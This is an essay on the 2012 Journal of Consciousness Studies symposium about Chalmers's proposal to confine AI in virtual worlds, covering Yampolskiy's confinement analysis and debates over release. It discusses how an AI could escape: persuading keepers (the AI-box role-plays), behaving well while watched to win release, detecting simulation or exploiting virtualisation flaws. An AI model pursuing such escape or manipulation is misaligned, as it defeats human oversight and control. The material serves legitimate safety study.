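# Responses to AI confinement in the 2012 Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium on the singularity

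## Chalmers's article and the two issues that answered it

AI confinement means keeping an artificial intelligence in an environment from which it cannot act on the outside world, or pass information to it without authorisation. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed to confine AI by building the first advanced systems inside virtual worlds and studying them there before giving them any access to ours. In 2012, two special issues of the journal carried 26 commentaries on the article, and the second also included Chalmers's response, *The Singularity: A Reply*.

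Most of the 2010 target article (a piece that a journal prints for others to comment on) is about the singularity in general. A singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity will also design better machines than people can, and those machines will be better designers in turn. Chalmers wanted to turn this into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and accept the consequences of denying it.

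### The argument for a singularity

The argument needs three labels. AI, in Chalmers's usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With these in hand, the premises run roughly as follows:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
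2. Once there is AI, AI+ will arrive soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will arrive soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than the singularity's enthusiasts were at the time. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on settling whether machines can be conscious.

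The argument depends heavily on its rider about defeaters. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create further intelligent systems. He avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion close to trivial. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people may lose the wish to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the AI+ systems may themselves decline to build successors. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

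He offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. He supports the second premise by arguing that whatever method yields AI will probably be one that engineers can extend, as they do almost every program. Brain emulation is harder to extend, because making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware would at least help to find a method that can be extended.

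The third premise restates Good's reasoning as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps will reach AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then be little more than 20 per cent, far short of superintelligence. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He suspects, however, that returns would increase, because even among humans small differences in design ability seem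 to produce large differences in what they design.

### Internal and external constraints

If no defeater turns up, the practical question is how designers can make a good outcome more likely. Chalmers divides the possible constraints on AI into two classes.

Internal constraints concern the structure of the AI itself. Designers might limit its capacities, for example by building a system that answers questions but has no goals of its own. Chalmers expects this approach to be unstable in the long run, because sooner or later somebody will create an AI with capacities like ours, if only by emulating a brain. He therefore focuses mostly on values. An emulated human would presumably start with human values, including their faults. Designers of any other kind of AI would have to instil suitable values, such as concern for human survival. If the AI is produced by learning or artificial evolution,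 they can only do this indirectly, by rewarding or selecting certain kinds of action. Even if the first generation has suitable values, its successors might not keep them. One precaution is to give early systems a strong aversion to creating other systems, which would be a deliberate use of what the main argument calls a motivational defeater.

Much of this assumes, as Hume did, that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any values. If Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject the values its makers gave it, which could be better or worse for us. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

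External constraints concern the relations between an AI and ourselves. Confinement is an external constraint that restricts the AI's contact with our world, and it can be applied whatever the AI values. In the ideal case, which Chalmers calls the leakproof singularity, a whole intelligence explosion takes place inside a virtual world from which nothing can leak, though he does not believe anyone could fully achieve this. He also concedes that commercial or military competition may push developers to ignore constraints of either kind, but he sets that problem aside to ask which constraints would be worth having in principle.

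Chalmers devotes about four of his article's 59 pages to confinement, but it is more prominent in his practical advice. Of the seven maxims for negotiating the singularity that he lists in a footnote, three concern confinement: create AI in virtual worlds, build no exits into them, and minimize the information that enters them.

### From a talk in Tucson to two special issues

Chalmers had thought about intelligence explosions since his student days, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to develop his ideas. He then gave the talk elsewhere, including in a plenary session at the Center for Consciousness Studies' conference *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2010) in Tucson, Arizona, that April. Uziel Awret (2012), guest editor of the special issues, recalls in his *Introduction* to the first that he and Chalmers discussed the talk at one of the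 conference's closing parties and agreed that it would suit a special edition of the journal. They would ask for commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, biologists and others, and Chalmers would respond.

This breadth was partly deliberate. Chalmers had complained in the target article that the discussion since Good had taken place mostly in Internet forums, popular books and workshops of the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. He wanted academic philosophers and scientists to join the discussion.

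Awret received enough invited and submitted papers to fill two issues. The journal's publisher, Imprint Academic, lists 13 commentaries in the first (volume 19, numbers 1–2), which leaves 13 for the second (numbers 7–8). Awret had announced Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's joint article for the first issue, but it appeared in the second. In his preview of the second issue, he did not mention Selmer Bringsjord or Eric Steinhart, who both contributed. The two issues came out again in 2016 as a single book, Awret's *The Singularity*.

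Two of the articles had two authors each, so there were 28 commentators. Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers among them: Daniel Dennett, Nick Bostrom, Barry Dainton, Jesse Prinz, Susan Schneider, Joseph Corabi, Richard Brown, Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart. Eight were AI researchers: Ray Kurzweil, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Murray Shanahan, Drew McDermott, Ben Goertzel, Igor Aleksander and Roman Yampolskiy. Another eight came from other fields: the economist Robin Hanson, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the psychologist Susan Blackmore, the physicist Frank Tipler, the mathematician Burton Voorhees, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and Arkady Plotnitsky from cultural studies. The rest were two writers, Damien Broderick and Pamela McCorduck, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute.

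Chalmers also sorted the articles by their attitude to the singularity. Four endorse the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven lean that way or at least treat the possibility sympathetically, three are mildly sceptical and about seven reject it wholeheartedly. These groups add up to 25 because he puts Brown's article in none of them. A separate count by main subject covers all 26, and the table combines the two counts.

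| Main subject | Endorse | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI or a singularity will come (12) | Schmidhuber; Tipler | McCorduck; Shulman and Bostrom | Prinz | Aleksander; Bringsjord; Greenfield; Heylighen; McDermott; Nunn; Plotnitsky |
| How to negotiate a singularity (3) | – | Goertzel; Yampolskiy | Hanson | – |
| Its character and consequences (3) | Hutter | Shanahan; Voorhees | – | – |
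| Consciousness (3, including Brown) | Kurzweil | – | Dennett | – |
| Personal identity (3) | – | Blackmore; Corabi and Schneider; Dainton | – | – |
| Links to other fields (2) | – | Broderick; Steinhart | – | – |

### How many wrote about confinement

Nearly half the articles, then, are mainly about whether there will be AI or a singularity at all, and every one of the wholehearted sceptics is in that group. This probably goes some way to explain why confinement got so little attention. Somebody who expects no AI+ has no pressing reason to ask how to hold one. The target article did not invite much discussion either. Chalmers remarks that most of the pieces on negotiating the singularity and on its consequences do not engage his article in depth, and he thinks this appropriate, since these were the areas where he had least to say. (Nor did the larger group go where he hoped. He was mildly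 disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis.)

Of the three articles on negotiating the singularity, only Yampolskiy's has confinement as its subject. At 21 pages, it makes up about a tenth of the commentary in the first issue. Goertzel proposes an AI that would watch over the development of other AIs, and Hanson would rely on law and contract. Awret classes Hanson's contracts as an external constraint, like confinement, but neither Goertzel nor Hanson writes about a sealed virtual world.

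In the other direct discussion, Heylighen objects to confinement as part of a broader attack on the idea of intelligence without a body and a surrounding world. Chalmers groups the article with those on whether there will be AI, though its title, "Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", might suggest that it is entirely about confinement. Awret similarly introduces Heylighen first as a critic of brain emulation and only later as a critic of virtual worlds.

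Six further articles discuss virtual worlds, for other purposes. Hutter (2012) uses them throughout *Can Intelligence Explode?* and coins the word "vorld" for them. He imagines a world like the online world Second Life, populated by uploaded human minds, and works out what an explosion there would be like for the inhabitants and for people watching from outside. The outsiders would soon lose track of events. If the inhabitants keep converting a fixed amount of matter into better computers, their activity may come to look like noise from outside, and if they keep taking over more matter, the outsiders can probably only flee. At one point Hutter imagines inhabitants who are denied contact with the outside world, but only to observe that if they also knew the computations underlying their world, they would not need to search for a theory of everything. In these scenarios he treats the virtual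 world as the setting of the singularity, not as a precaution against one.

Shanahan's *Satori Before Singularity* (2012) is about whether an AI+ could outgrow the human sense of a separate self, and it says nothing about confinement. In passing, Shanahan imagines human-level AIs making rapid progress in a utopian virtual environment without competition for resources. He also suggests that if intelligence requires a body, a virtual body in a good enough simulation may well be enough.

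In the remaining four articles, the simulated beings are or may be us. Much of Dainton's 44-page article, the longest in the first issue, is about the possibility that we already live in a simulation. Prinz uses the same possibility to argue that we are probably doomed, and Chalmers names Shulman and Bostrom's paper as a third that discusses it. Brown uses simulated worlds to raise problems for Chalmers's view of consciousness.

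The other sixteen articles are by Aleksander, Blackmore, Bringsjord, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dennett, Greenfield, Kurzweil, McCorduck, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky, Schmidhuber, Steinhart, Tipler and Voorhees. Neither Chalmers in his reply nor Awret in his introduction reports that any of them discusses virtual worlds. Their descriptions are short and may have left something out, since both men also describe Shanahan's article without mentioning its two remarks on virtual environments. Sixteen is therefore best taken as an upper limit on the number of articles with nothing on the subject.

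## Chalmers's case that a sealed virtual world would still leak

Chalmers's interest in confinement begins with the need to test an AI. Before giving an AI access to our world, designers will want to check that it is benign, meaning that its values make that access safe, however carefully they chose those values. In section 7 of the target article, Chalmers asks where they should test it, at least for early AI and AI+ systems that do not derive from human brains.

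An AI with a body may compete with people for space and energy, and it can injure them. Designers could limit its physical powers and its need for resources, but Chalmers would rather not share an environment with it at all. He proposes keeping it in a virtual world simulated on a computer. The AI can do as it likes there without acting directly on anything outside, and its makers can study its behaviour and internal processing in many different settings.

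In the ideal case, which Chalmers calls the leakproof singularity, the makers would write the laws of the virtual world so that no action inside it could create a way out. Chalmers contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, where people in a simulation can leave it by taking a red pill. People outside would monitor the whole intelligence explosion.

Chalmers had already presented the idea in his talk at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, a blog post from the following day, reports that Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superintelligence and also the safest. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) adds that the makers of the simulated world could adjust it to favour pro-human traits and drive anti-human ones to extinction.

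### What "impossible, or at least pointless" means

Chalmers says that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI has to affect us in some way to be useful or even interesting. At the very least we have to observe it, and as soon as we do, information passes from its world into ours.

The reasoning behind the phrase supports only one claim, that no virtual world can be both leakproof and useful, though the phrase is easily read as making two. A world that sends out no information may well be possible, but nobody would have a reason to build it. Darren Reynolds, a commenter on Wood's post, understood the talk the same way. He thought a leakproof simulation might be possible, though very difficult, and that it would be pointless because nobody would get any information out of it.

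On this reading, the claim is correct but modest, because it applies to every simulation that anyone looks at. Even a weather model "leaks" whenever a forecaster reads its output, so leaking does not by itself make a simulation dangerous.

A few paragraphs later, Chalmers makes a much stronger claim: "Confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible". This claim is about a system escaping, whereas the earlier one was about the passage of information. It is also a prediction that depends on what an AI++ could do and would want to do. The steps in between have to connect the two claims.

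### From leaking information to releasing the system

In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked what it would mean for a virtual intelligence to leak into our world, and suggested that it might be like a hologram from *Star Trek* gone wrong. The question is fair, because Chalmers uses "leak" for both information and systems.

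Chalmers answers that a system gets out when people let it out. Its makers will presumably keep some way of giving it more access to our world, such as an Internet connection, control of physical devices or a body, because many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on such access. People therefore control the most important way out, and the laws of the simulated world cannot block it.

The leak of information matters because what the keepers see and hear affects what they decide. Chalmers says that an AI+ that knows we exist and can communicate with us could presumably say or do many things to persuade people to give it access. An AI++ would find this straightforward, because it could work out from human psychology which communications would succeed. He concludes that an AI++ that can communicate with us and wants to leave will leave.

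A leak of information results in an escape only if the information reaches someone who can release the system, changes that person's mind and leads them to act. Keepers could try to interrupt this sequence at any point, for example by making sure that nobody who observes the system can release it alone. Chalmers does not discuss such arrangements. His reasoning suggests that they would slow an AI++ without stopping it, but they could matter a good deal with a weaker system.

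Information from an AI can also do harm even if the AI never escapes. If people build a machine to an AI's design, the AI has affected our world without leaving its own. Chalmers's emphasis on release makes this easy to overlook.

Pigliucci also wondered why people could not simply unplug the machines that run the virtual world. Chalmers has moral doubts about switching a simulation off. There is also a practical difficulty, because the people who could pull the plug would have to want to, and an AI would have been trying to influence them.

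Chalmers's argument would apply even if the software were perfect. This makes it more general, but it also means that he says almost nothing about the technical side of confinement. Another commenter on Wood's post, gwern, pointed out that virtualised operating systems, which run inside a simulated computer, have a long history of successful attacks. An AI that found a flaw of this kind might not need anyone's permission to leave.

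### The AI-box role-plays

As evidence about persuasion, Chalmers cites in a footnote role-plays that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute organised in 2002. Yudkowsky had kept meeting people who thought an AI would be safe in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and who could not imagine anything it might say to make them release it. In each game, he played the AI and an opponent played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages privately for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game, in March, or $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers released the AI, but the players had agreed to reveal only the outcome.

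Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for future games. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real-world value. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the agreed time is up and make the decision alone. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily, not if the gatekeeper is tricked or accepts information that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The games therefore test whether a gatekeeper will decide to release a system, but not the harm that information could do by itself.

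Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who released the AI in the first of these, later wrote for the symposium and continued to support confinement.

In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, published in the first special issue, Yampolskiy (2011) complains that the role-plays were unscientific and that their protocol was explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. They were unscientific, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games with the same person playing the AI are very weak evidence of how often persuasion would work. The secrecy rule also prevents anyone from finding out why it worked when it did. Yudkowsky's reason for the rule was that sceptics who knew what had happened would say that it would not have convinced them.

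The complaint about the design is only partly right. Yudkowsky's opponents had said that nothing could persuade them, and one release refutes that claim, however unrepresentative the game. But it does not show that confinement is impossible, because the protocol rules out precautions that a real project could take, such as using a committee of gatekeepers or letting gatekeepers end the conversation early. Yudkowsky lists committees among the variants that other people might try. The two losses also fit the suspicion that gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose, though two games are too few to establish it.

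### Keeping information from leaking in

Chalmers argues that an AI++ might not need to talk to anybody to get out. If it had access to human texts, it could easily model much of our psychology and then behave, within its own world, in ways that would lead anybody watching to release it. Its makers therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as systems from leaking out. They should not communicate directly with the AI or give it access to information about people.

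Chalmers stressed this point in his 2009 talk. Wood quotes him as saying, "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". In Wood's summary, people need to see what happens inside the simulation, but the intelligences inside it must not be able to see how people react.

Restricting what an AI knows about the outside world makes escape harder, but it also makes the AI's behaviour more informative, a reason Chalmers leaves implicit. The purpose of the virtual world is to find out whether an AI is benign. If the AI knows that people are watching and understands what they hope to see, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because a dangerous system that wanted its freedom would behave well too.

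Ignorance also limits the test, because an AI that has never heard of humans cannot show how it would treat them. Popular Science describes a plan to favour pro-human traits, but this would seem to require humans, or something very like them, in the virtual world, and an AI could learn about us from either. The makers might instead watch how the AI treats the other inhabitants of its world. They would still have to guess whether it would treat us the same way, since we would be far less capable than it and would have kept it confined.

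Even without texts or conversation, some information gets in, because an inhabitant may be able to infer things about the designers from the virtual world's design. Chalmers advises the makers to minimise quirks and any hint that the world was designed. He jokes about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would look for evidence of design that exposed their creators' weaknesses. Gwern's comment on Wood's post suggests that the problem would grow over time. A virtual world capable of producing an AI would need constant data and adjustment from outside, and every intervention could give the inhabitants something to study.

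Chalmers argues that an AI++ might well find hints that its makers had missed. If it found none, it might still devise escape strategies based on the possibility that various kinds of designers had made its world. He concludes that the leakproof singularity is an unattainable ideal and that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will.

I think the conclusion is stronger than the last two steps allow.

 

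Chalmers says that escape would be straightforward for an AI++ in open communication with its keepers. He says only that an AI++ that knows nothing about people "might" find hints and "might" devise strategies, and he gives no example of a strategy that would work on designers it knows nothing about. His argument supports a serious worry that a well-isolated AI++ would escape, but hardly near certainty. In Chalmers's defence, our failure to think of a strategy is weak evidence that none would occur to a system so much more intelligent than we are.

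The conclusion also depends on the AI++ wanting to leave, and Chalmers does not argue that it would. Martin Budden, another commenter on Wood's post, suggests that intelligent beings are likely to ask where they came from, and that once they had worked out the answer they would become curious about the world outside. A system that wanted more computing power might also have a motive to leave. But on the Humean view of values that Chalmers favours, a superintelligence might equally have no wish to leave.

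### Which steps need a superintelligence

Some steps of Chalmers's argument concern AI+, others concern AI++, and some apply to any program. The table gives the weakest kind of system for which his reasoning supports each step.

| Step | What crosses the boundary | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|
| Observation lets information out | Information, outwards | Any program |
| People are able to release the system | The system, outwards | Any program |
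| A system that communicates with people can persuade them to release it | Information in both directions, then the system | AI+, though Chalmers is confident only about AI++ |
| A system that merely knows about people can win release by its behaviour | Information inwards and then outwards, then the system | AI++ |
| The design of the world gives away something about its designers | Information, inwards | AI++, if the system is to use it to escape |
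| A system without any such evidence can still find a way out | Information outwards, then the system | AI++ |

Weaker systems may be capable of more than this suggests. A human did the persuading in the role-plays, so if they are evidence at all, they are evidence about AI at roughly human level. Gwern noted that ordinary applications have detected whether they were running on a virtualised system. Detecting a simulation is much easier than understanding who built it, and does not require superintelligence. Access to human texts does not require it either. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they start with the kind of information that Chalmers wanted to keep out, whatever use they can make of it.

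### Why Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds

Chalmers thinks confining an AI++ is probably hopeless, but he sees better prospects for early AI and AI+. If the makers build no exits and avoid communication, they can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they can observe these systems without giving them control over our world. He admits that the method is not foolproof, but argues that we should "certainly" design AI in virtual worlds because a virtual world is almost certainly safer than a physical body.

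Most of the objections to the leakproof ideal do not undermine this comparison, because a leaky barrier can still be better than none. Budden's objection about upbringing is a more serious challenge. He argued that an intelligence that evolved in isolation might be too alien for us to deal with and would probably see us as its jailers, while one that grew up at least partly in contact with people might regard them as rather dim-witted parents and feel some affection for them. If he is right, confinement gives an AI fewer opportunities to do harm but makes it more likely to want to, and Chalmers compares only the opportunities. Budden had no evidence for his prediction, but the claim that virtual worlds are almost certainly safer holds only if he is wrong or the effect is small.

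Chalmers condenses his advice on both internal and external constraints into seven maxims, which amount to the following:

1. If possible, begin with AI based on human beings, by emulating or enhancing human brains.
2. If that is not possible, give AI systems values that are friendly to humans.
3. Make the first AI systems averse to creating successors.
4. Proceed slowly.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
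6. Give those worlds no exits that their inhabitants could use.
7. Let in as little information as possible.

Wood's summary of the 2009 talk contains earlier versions of the last four maxims, but with "no external input" in place of the seventh. The change to minimising input fits the article's admission that inhabitants can always learn something from the design of their world. The sixth maxim closes only the exits inside the world, not the one that humans control.

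The first and seventh maxims are also in tension. An emulated human brain would arrive with a lifetime's knowledge of people, so restricting its input would come too late. Chalmers avoids an outright contradiction by recommending virtual worlds for AI that is not based on humans. But if human-based AI comes first, as he would prefer, his protection against leaks inwards will do little for the first systems.

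### Two ways to build the world

Chalmers considers two designs for a virtual world. In one, the makers simulate something like an entire physical world, including the minds of its inhabitants. The processing load would be enormous, particularly if they had to simulate a brain down to its microphysics. The speed and capacity of the computer running the world would also limit any growth in intelligence.

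The other design gives the virtual world a relatively simple physics and runs the minds as separate processes. Chalmers notes that existing virtual worlds often work this way, and it uses computing power much more efficiently. But the inhabitants would find it harder to examine and improve their own minds. When they investigated their bodies, they would presumably find no brains, and they would probably become Cartesian dualists, believing that mind and body are separate. They could try to build computers inside their world and create AI on those, but that would bring back the limits of the full simulation. For an intelligence explosion to happen, the makers would have to give them some special way to monitor and reprogram their own thinking.

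In his contribution to the symposium, Richard Brown observed that the inhabitants of a world designed this way would reach the same dualist conclusion even if they had no consciousness. Chalmers agreed in his reply and suggested the name "process dualism", since the inhabitants would have discovered that two distinct sorts of process govern their world and their behaviour.

The discovery creates a difficulty for confinement that Chalmers does not mention. An inhabitant who finds that nothing inside its head controls its behaviour has good evidence that something outside the visible world does. Chalmers tells designers to remove this sort of hint. A full simulation would avoid it but may be impractical. Special access to their own code would give the inhabitants a further clue.

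### Lifting the barriers in stages

Both designs make an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world less likely, at least while computing power is scarce. Chalmers sees some advantage in this, because people could examine early AI and AI+ without worrying about an explosion. If they disliked what they found, they could leave the systems in isolation, or slow the simulation down while they worked on different systems in other virtual worlds. He suggests that people might make this decision when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves.

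If the systems seemed likely to be helpful, and further growth in their intelligence seemed desirable, the makers could remove the barriers gradually. They would first allow limited communication, then later connect the systems to bodies or devices in our world and give them access to their own code. Chalmers claims only that this might give us some control over the intelligence explosion.

Starting with conversation is sensible in that it is easier to withdraw than a body, but it is also the channel that Chalmers considers most useful to a system seeking release. Once communication began, the AI could influence its keepers' decisions about further access. Their best evidence would come from before that point, and the more the AI had already worked out about the people watching it, the less that evidence would be worth.

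## Yampolskiy's defence of confinement and the dispute over release

Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, addressed the technical side of confinement, which Chalmers had largely not discussed. He borrowed a framework from computer security to state the leakproofing problem formally.

Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. This is a more practical goal than Chalmers's leakproof ideal because it allows messages that the keepers have approved, so an AI can be useful to them while confined.

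Yampolskiy's paper surveys the routes by which an AI might escape and proposes safeguards against them. He argues that a more secure environment "might delay" the harm from a singularity while people benefit from the superintelligence, but he does not claim that it would prevent the harm.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Yampolskiy adapted a problem that is much older than the debate about the singularity. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a running program from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it. A firm that runs somebody else's payroll software on its confidential records, for example, wants the results but does not want the software to pass the records to anyone else. Lampson used examples to mark the boundaries of the problem and stated conditions that any solution would have to meet.

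As with the payroll software, people want to use a confined AI but do not trust it. In Lampson's problem, though, the caller already owns the information and can safely receive whatever the program sends back. The nearest equivalent to the caller in AI confinement is the keeper, and Chalmers had argued that the keeper is the person an AI would try to persuade. A system that fully met Lampson's conditions could still deliver the AI's arguments to someone able to release it.

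Yampolskiy's definition does not remove this difficulty. If the keepers have the authority to release the AI and it talks them into doing so, they have authorised the release. Safeguards on the channel therefore need to be combined with a rule about what the keepers may authorise, and Yampolskiy proposes a very strict one.

### What Chalmers concedes

Awret calls Yampolskiy's article a "detailed and well-reasoned analysis" of external constraints. In a five-sentence reply, Chalmers describes the article as excellent and its analysis as thorough, finds the antecedent in Lampson especially interesting, and says he does not have much to add. He is "not sure" he agrees that an AI should never be released, and gives a one-sentence reason.

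He concedes that Yampolskiy has analysed the issues well and that they have a history in computer security. He does not say that the proposed safeguards would hold a superintelligence, and he does not withdraw his claim that confining one to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible. He also does not flatly reject the rule against release.

The two men agree that confinement can provide extra time and that nobody should rely on it permanently. Yampolskiy later made the second point more bluntly in *The AI containment problem*, an essay for a general audience that had appeared by June 2022. He calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. This may not be a change of mind, since he had promised only a delay in the 2012 abstract.

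Chalmers would use confinement to inspect early systems and then decide whether to release them. Yampolskiy's plan includes no release stage. He wants people to benefit from a superintelligence while it is still confined, and to look for a lasting solution in the meantime.

### The argument over release

Yampolskiy's rule is that "an AI should never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, quote this as a pessimistic answer to a specific question: if experts could test a superintelligence in perfect confinement, could they verify that it was harmless? On that reading, his argument is short:

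1. Nobody should release an AI without first verifying that it is harmless.
2. Tests in confinement cannot verify this.
3. So nobody should ever release a confined AI.

A rule with no exceptions also gives the AI less to argue about. If keepers may release it under certain conditions, it can persuade them that those conditions have been met. But people still have to follow the rule. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's role-plays could refuse for any reason, and they still sometimes gave in.

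Chalmers questions the rule even for cases where there is reason to believe that the AI is benign. His reply contains the first two of these premises, and the third is needed to reach the conclusion:

1. Somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later.
2. It is better if the first unconfined AI+ is benign.
3. Releasing a confined AI+ that seems benign makes it more likely that the first unconfined one will be.
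4. So the keepers should sometimes release a confined AI+.

Neither author gives probabilities, but a toy calculation shows how much the case for release depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an AI+ that has passed its tests is benign. Let *d* be the probability that somebody else will produce a dangerous unconfined AI+, and *s* the probability that a benign AI+ already at large would stop it from doing serious harm. If the keepers never release their system, things go well with probability 1 − *d*. If they release it, things go well with probability *p*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

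This assumes that the three probabilities are independent, that releasing a dangerous system always ends badly and that a confined system stays confined. It also leaves out any good a released AI might do. The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *s* | Good outcome if released | Good outcome if never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 50% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
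| Dangerous rival unlikely | 90% | 5% | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| No protection from rivals | 90% | 50% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Weaker evidence from tests | 60% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Release is the better choice in the starting case, but changing any one of the three numbers as the other cases do reverses the answer. When *s* is zero, release cannot be better, however good the tests are, because it adds a risk without removing any.

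### Would somebody build an unconfined AI+ anyway?

The reply gives no argument for "probably inevitable" beyond the progress of technology, but the target article adds that competition gives developers a reason to skip confinement. Chalmers reports in a footnote that he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to develop AI first. This was an informal conversation, but the reasoning applies at least as well to confinement as to AI in general.

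Yampolskiy's own view of confinement gives Chalmers some further support. If secure confinement is unlikely to last, a system that nobody releases may still escape, at a time nobody has chosen. Keeping it confined is then less safe than the toy calculation assumes.

On the other side, government bans are the kind of obstacle that Chalmers thinks is most likely to prevent a singularity, and he doubts only that they would work indefinitely. The premise also requires that somebody produce a *dangerous* unconfined AI+. If other developers would probably produce benign ones, there is less reason to hurry.

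The larger weakness is that "inevitable" doesn't specify a date. In the target article, Chalmers was prepared to wait centuries for AI. If the nearest rival is thirty years away, releasing an AI+ now gives up thirty years in which people could test it further or find the permanent solution that Yampolskiy hopes for. So the first premise supports releasing a system when a dangerous rival is close, not simply when the system has passed its tests. Yampolskiy's rule forbids even that, because it applies "regardless of circumstances", including when a worse system is about to appear.

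### Would a benign first system protect us?

The case for release depends on whether a benign first AI+ could do anything about the systems that come after it. A benign first AI+ is surely better than a dangerous one, but Chalmers's target article warns that we can expect disaster, by the standard of our own values, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values "at any point", so a good start is not enough.

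The order in which AI+ systems appear may matter. Chalmers considers whether one ambitious AI+ could set off an intelligence explosion alone, and observes that if it is not the first to appear, other AI+ systems may be able to control it and prevent AI++. An established benign AI+ might similarly restrain a dangerous one that appeared later.

A perfectly benign AI+ would be safe to release, but it might have no interest in policing other machines. To protect us, it would need both the wish and the power to do so, and the more power it had, the more harm it could do if its keepers had misjudged it.

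Chalmers himself also raises a problem for this kind of protection, one page before he answers Yampolskiy. Ben Goertzel had proposed an AI that would prevent others from building AI+. Chalmers objects that such an AI would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, and he expects that somebody would have an ordinary system one level higher by the time it was ready. A similar problem seems to apply to an AI+ that developers have built carefully, confined and tested at length. A less careful project may produce an unconfined AI+ first, or may soon overtake the careful one.

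The benign system is likely to be overtaken if it doesn't improve itself or design successors, but it may not stay benign if it does. Chalmers's maxims advise against letting early systems create successors, which might not keep their values. Protection is still possible, but Chalmers needs the chance of it to be substantial, and his reply gives no reason to think that it is.

### Can good behaviour in confinement show that a system is benign?

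Yampolskiy's case is most promising here, and Alfonseca and colleagues offer what looks like a proof of his second premise. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether *T* halts on *I*, for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

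The proof is valid, but it supports Yampolskiy's position much less than it seems to. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer about *every* program, whereas the keepers have to judge only one system and can refuse to release it whenever they are unsure. A checker that approved only programs it could prove harmless would never approve a dangerous one. Such a checker would keep some harmless programs confined, but it is consistent with Turing's result.

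Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods are possible and might get their error rate as small as one likes, though never to zero. They doubt that mathematical proofs about programs would help with a superintelligence, because existing techniques work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This doubt about current techniques is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem.

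The dispute depends on what "verifying" means in Yampolskiy's first premise. If it means certainty, the keepers will never have it, but then the premise is very demanding, and Chalmers can reply that waiting also has risks. If it means strong evidence, the question is how strong the evidence from confinement could be.

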